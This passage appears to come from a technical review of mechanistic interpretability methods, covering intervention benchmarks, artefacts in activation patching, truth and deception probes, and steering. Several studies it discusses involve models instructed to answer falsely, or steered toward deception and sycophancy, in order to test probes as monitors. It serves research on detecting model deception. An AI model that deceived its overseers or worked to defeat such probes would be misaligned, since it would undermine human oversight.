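The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of 2025 applies a similar test to more tasks and newer models. It includes two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, school science questions, part of RAVEL, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

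For each task, researchers write down a variable that the model might compute, such as whether an addition carries a one. A method's score is the share of cases where swapping its part of the activation changes the answer as that variable predicts. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on the benchmark, along with earlier baselines. These are the baselines for Gemma-2-2B at each method's best layer:

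| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Order of the choices | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85% | 67% | 70% | 93% | 35% |
| Mask over single neurons | 71% | 65% | 58% | 84% | 43% |
| Mask over SAE latents | 72% | 56% | 59% | 65% | 44% |
| Mask over principal components | 70% | 53% | 56% | 81% | 44% |
| Swap the whole activation | 62% | 57% | 56% | 77% | 35% |

SAE latents never beat plain neurons by more than a point here, and they trailed by 19 points on the variable for the order of the choices. They did worse than swapping everything on that variable and on country. DAS led on every variable except the carry, where it only matched swapping everything. But in Llama-3.1-8B, DAS had the best baseline score for the carry too, at 65%. Gemma may not represent the carry as a separate variable, or DAS may have failed to find it, and the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations.

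Later methods have raised the scores. One competition team added nonlinear steps to DAS and improved the best result for Llama-3.1-8B from 64% to 79% on country and from 70% to 79% on language. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. This concern may apply less to the team's most complex version, which uses its extra network only during training.

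*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own local directions. On RAVEL, it beat SAEs and principal components by 3 to 16 points, and it beat neuron masks in five of six cases. The November 2026 paper *Programmable Semantic Interventions* scored below plain DAS in all six RAVEL comparisons, but it beat the other published methods in five of them.

SAEBench's fact-editing metric, which Chanin could not check against known features, is another version of RAVEL. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores of 0.70 for Cause and 0.74 for Isolation for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The procedure differs from MIB's, so these scores don't show that the gap with DAS has closed.

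MIB also tests circuits, which allows a comparison between interventions and a known answer. In the language models, it replaces activations outside a circuit with those from a contrasting prompt, then measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the intact model's. Zero is best, and random circuits score about 0.7. In InterpBench, it can score the methods against known circuits, and higher scores are better.

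On the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2, EAP had a distance of 0.03 with activations from contrasting prompts and 0.29 with average activations, where lower is better. On the known circuits, the version with average activations did better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73. The language-model test also inserts activations from contrasting prompts, which presumably favours methods that do the same, so a method's lead on intervention scores may partly reflect its similarity to the scoring procedure. The two kinds of test don't always conflict, since a version of EAP-IG did well on both, with a distance of 0.03 in GPT-2 and a score of 0.81 on the known circuits.

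### When part of an activation does more than the whole

DAS can also produce an effect that the model would never produce by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks that scores the size of an intervention's effect. Swapping the DAS direction typically had 2.1 to 3.1 times the effect of swapping the whole activation, although the whole activation contains everything DAS could swap. After a correction to the code, difference-in-means and ordinary probes came close to the effect of the whole swap on 19 tasks. Only DAS, whose training rewards a larger effect, consistently exceeded it.

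This can happen in a model whose state has two entries. The first entry varies with the input, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second entry, which happens to be 0 for every input. If one prompt gives the state (0, 0) and another gives (2, 0), swapping the whole state between them doesn't change the output, because the second entry stays at 0.

Swapping only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes the state to (1, 1). This changes the second entry, and therefore the output. DAS would count this as a success, even though the model never uses the first entry. The intervention itself moved the information into the second entry, where later layers could read it. The state (1, 1) never occurs in normal use.

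Huang and colleagues chose swaps over arbitrary edits because most conceivable edits set values that no input produces. As the example showed, a swap can still create an impossible combination from two real states, so it is useful to compare each result with that of swapping the whole activation. If swapping only part of the activation has a larger effect, the difference needs an explanation. It may be an artefact, or the rest of the activation may contain information that pushes the other way. By CausalGym's measure, DAS was less selective than the whole swap in seven of nine model sizes, so selectivity is not a reason to prefer it in those models.

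RAVEL and MIB are less exposed to this problem because they count correct answers, so pushing the output further than necessary does not raise the score. The advantage over a whole swap can also be small. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* changed the answer correctly 80.1% of the time for the variable that affects it, compared with 79.0% for its reproduction of DAS, 77.2% for a whole swap, and 40.5% for a random subspace.

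Interventions can also miss a direction that the model uses. RAVEL changes only the last token of a name. If another token holds a second copy of the continent, the answer may stay the same, which gives the correct direction a low score.

Steering can suggest that a model uses a feature it doesn't use, even without producing unusual states. Suppose the later layers use the first entry of a state, harmfulness, to determine whether to refuse a request, and don't use the second entry, formality. If harmful requests in the data tend to be formal, the difference-in-means direction for formality might be (0.5, 1). Steering along it makes the model refuse more, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that formality causes refusal, even though changing the formality entry alone would have no effect.

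The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still rates causal methods as the strongest evidence available, but warns that patching can introduce artefacts and that conclusions depend on the set-up. These limits also apply to the birth-year test on Llama-2-7B, which took its reference direction from DAS.

### A truth probe and the latents behind it

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues compared what a truth probe reads with what affects a model's answers. They asked Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements as true or false and instructed it to answer incorrectly. The probe's direction w, taken from layer 20, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

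They ranked the 16,384 latents of a public SAE at the same layer in two ways. One ranking used |w · d_i|, which measures how strongly a latent's direction d_i aligns with the probe w. The other used the average size of the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False) with respect to the latent's activation. The top 100 of each ranking shared 12 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 latents.

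They then subtracted groups of latents from the activation, leaving the SAE's error in place, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only latents was smaller when they chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, with shared latents flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only latents 8.5%.

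Another comparison gives a different impression of the probe:

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 latents high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |

The second row comes from a learned selection that accounts for how active each latent is. Only 3 of its 16 latents were among the 16 most aligned with the probe, but removing all 16 flipped almost as many answers as deleting the whole direction. So the probe's direction did affect the model's answers, which is more favorable to probes than the paper's title suggests. The alignment ranking failed because a latent can align with the probe but rarely be active, which is also why w_r · d_i is a poor measure of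 importance in a reward model.

The 16 shared latents appear to carry information about truth, not just a tendency to write "True". In a sample of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Some imbalance was inevitable because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. But accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that roughly 72 of the 86 changes were on true statements, and a general bias towards "True" wouldn't explain so high a share. Removing the latents didn't make the model more honest, though, so they are better described as evidence for truth than as a mechanism for deception.

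Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of the main analysis because which latents ranked as most important depended on the strength of the penalty. Training accuracy was at least 98% at every strength, but only 4 of the top 30 latents under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 with no penalty.

### When a probe and the answer disagree

A mismatch between a reward model's score and a probe for that score points to a fault in the probe, but a probe may disagree with a language model's output because the two concern different things.

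In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight language models on questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted a linear probe on questions whose premises agreed with common sense, then applied it to 80 whose premises didn't. The correct answer was the one the premises supported. The probe gave it at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Applying the output matrix to the intermediate state gave 50% to 58% accuracy, so the probe picked up something that the output direction missed at that depth.

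They then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the information. They paired questions such as whether A causes B and whether B causes A, and found the main direction in which the activations of each pair differ. Deleting that direction removed 96% of the difference between the two questions' next-word probabilities, while deleting a random direction removed none. But shifting the activations along it didn't reliably change the answer. Replacing the whole state with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers.

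The deletion result is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the main difference between two states should make their outputs similar, whatever that difference represents. Another method, designed to erase all linearly readable information about the answer, removed only 22% of the difference, so most of what the first deletion removed may have been other differences between the questions.

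The whole-state result is also close to guaranteed. Ding and Zhang intervened at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, so at most one layer remained. Replacing the last token's state there nearly amounts to copying the other question's answer. The exact readout would have been more informative at this depth. After the last layer, a push's effect on the yes-or-no gap depends on the push's dot product with u_Yes − u_No, adjusted for the normalisation, so a researcher could calculate whether the push was too small or pointed in the wrong direction.

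*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tests whether a probe can be used to correct a model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B answered each medical exam question ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was long and the model got the same question right in at least 60% of its attempts. A probe distinguished these mistakes from other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy. None of 29 ways of steering the model with directions like the probe's improved accuracy on 1,273 questions, although the same code could steer refusals.

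The probe was fairly weak. Always choosing the more common type of mistake would give 66.7% accuracy, and the probe's balanced accuracy, which weights both types equally, was 62.3%, though the abstract gives 71.6%. The probe read the last token of a finished answer. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached only 54.4%, where chance was 50%. The signal may mostly reflect a mistake that has already happened, which steering could hardly prevent.

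Liu's explanation is that the direction overlaps with information the model needs. Erasing the direction reduced accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. Liu also cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues that steering moves activations outside the set that prompts can produce, so steering along even a correct direction might not have the expected effect.

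### Different probes, different directions

Liu's probe weights and difference-in-means directions classified three types of mistake equally well, with about 51% accuracy, but the cosines between them were only 0.23 to 0.54. The theory section predicts such differences in direction even when both methods work properly. Without a known readout, their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either set of directions.

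Neither logistic regression nor difference-in-means is consistently better in interventions. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected the behaviour better and difference-in-means steered it better. For sycophancy, the reverse was true, which they attribute partly to the training data. They also found that the best layer for steering could be much earlier than the best layer for detection.

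They scaled every push to cover the same gap between the class averages, following Marks and Tegmark. This makes the difference-in-means push longer than the logistic one, as the theory section explained. The extra length may explain some of its advantage on deception and high stakes, and makes its worse result on sycophancy more notable.

Different vectors can steer the same behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. At the last layer, this is possible because any two vectors with the same dot product with the readout direction change the logit gap by the same amount, apart from the effect of normalisation. A researcher who knows only that a vector works therefore can't recover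 the readout direction from it.

### Tracing a circuit towards a probe

Circuit tracing normally starts from a token's logit and works backwards to find what raised it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, start from a probe's score instead. They replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate them, and trace which transcoder latents contribute to

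S = θ · h

where θ is the probe's direction and h the residual stream at a chosen layer. The algebra is the same as for a reward head, so the researcher can split the score among the parts that wrote to the residual stream.

Tracing back from a probe can explain how a model detects a concept that never reaches its output. For example, in a harassment report that quotes an insult, the next word might be a neutral one such as "removed". Tracing back from a toxicity probe might show how the model detected the insult, even if tracing back from that word does not.

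In Gemma-2-2B, removing latents found only in the toxicity probe's circuit lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those found only in the next word's circuit changed the word every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's latents lowered its score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the word in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same test left the truthfulness score unchanged.

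Palit and colleagues conclude that the model detects concepts and generates words with separable mechanisms. This result follows partly from their selection, because they chose each group of latents for its influence on one target and excluded latents that influenced both. The result is good evidence that the tracing finds latents that affect their target, but not that the model reads θ.

Unlike a reward head, a fitted probe is not part of the network, so it can rely on activity that no later layer uses. Tracing will still faithfully explain where that activity came from. Random directions would make a useful control, since each would also have a circuit whose removal lowers its score. A circuit for toxicity would be more interesting if removing it also changed a behaviour that should depend on toxicity, such as refusal.

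They also predicted a probe's accuracy from the shape of its circuit, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the model making the predictions could be trained on a concept at one layer and tested on the same concept at the next, where the probe and the circuit are probably similar. Leaving whole concepts out of training and testing on those would be a stronger test.

### Which reward-head checks carry over

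Several exact checks work in a generative model if the researcher replaces the reward with the difference between two tokens' logits, and w_r with the difference between those tokens' output vectors.

| Check | Does it work in a generative model? |
|---|---|
| Add up each component's direct contribution | Yes, for the logit gap |
| Patch the last MLP and compare the change with its exact term | Yes, for the logit gap |
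| Recover the readout by regression on the final state | Yes, if the target is the logit gap |
| Measure how much of the output lies in an SAE's error | Yes, for an SAE on the final state |
| Compare a probe's weights with the readout | Only if the probe predicts which of the two words the model will write |
| Edit the head to remove a bias | Not in the same way, because the output matrix serves every word |

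With Gemma 2, these checks should use the logits before the tanh step. As in a reward model, the checks can reveal missing normalisation gains, misaligned tokens and badly fitted probes. They are worth running before testing a concept without a known direction, because a pipeline that can't recover u_True − u_False from the final state is unlikely to do better with deception.

The output vectors can't validate the deception probe. Even if a truth probe matched u_True − u_False perfectly, it might have learned which word the model was about to write rather than whether the statement was true. Prompts that tell the model to answer falsely help separate these two possibilities, but the output vectors then no longer give the direction that a truth probe should find.

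A reward model gives one score to a whole response, whereas a generative model produces a response one token at a time. A deceptive paragraph may therefore involve hundreds of token choices, each with its own alternatives and readout directions. A researcher can compare the total log-probabilities of an honest and a deceptive version, but each term in the totals comes from a different state, so the comparison doesn't yield a single vector to test the probe against.
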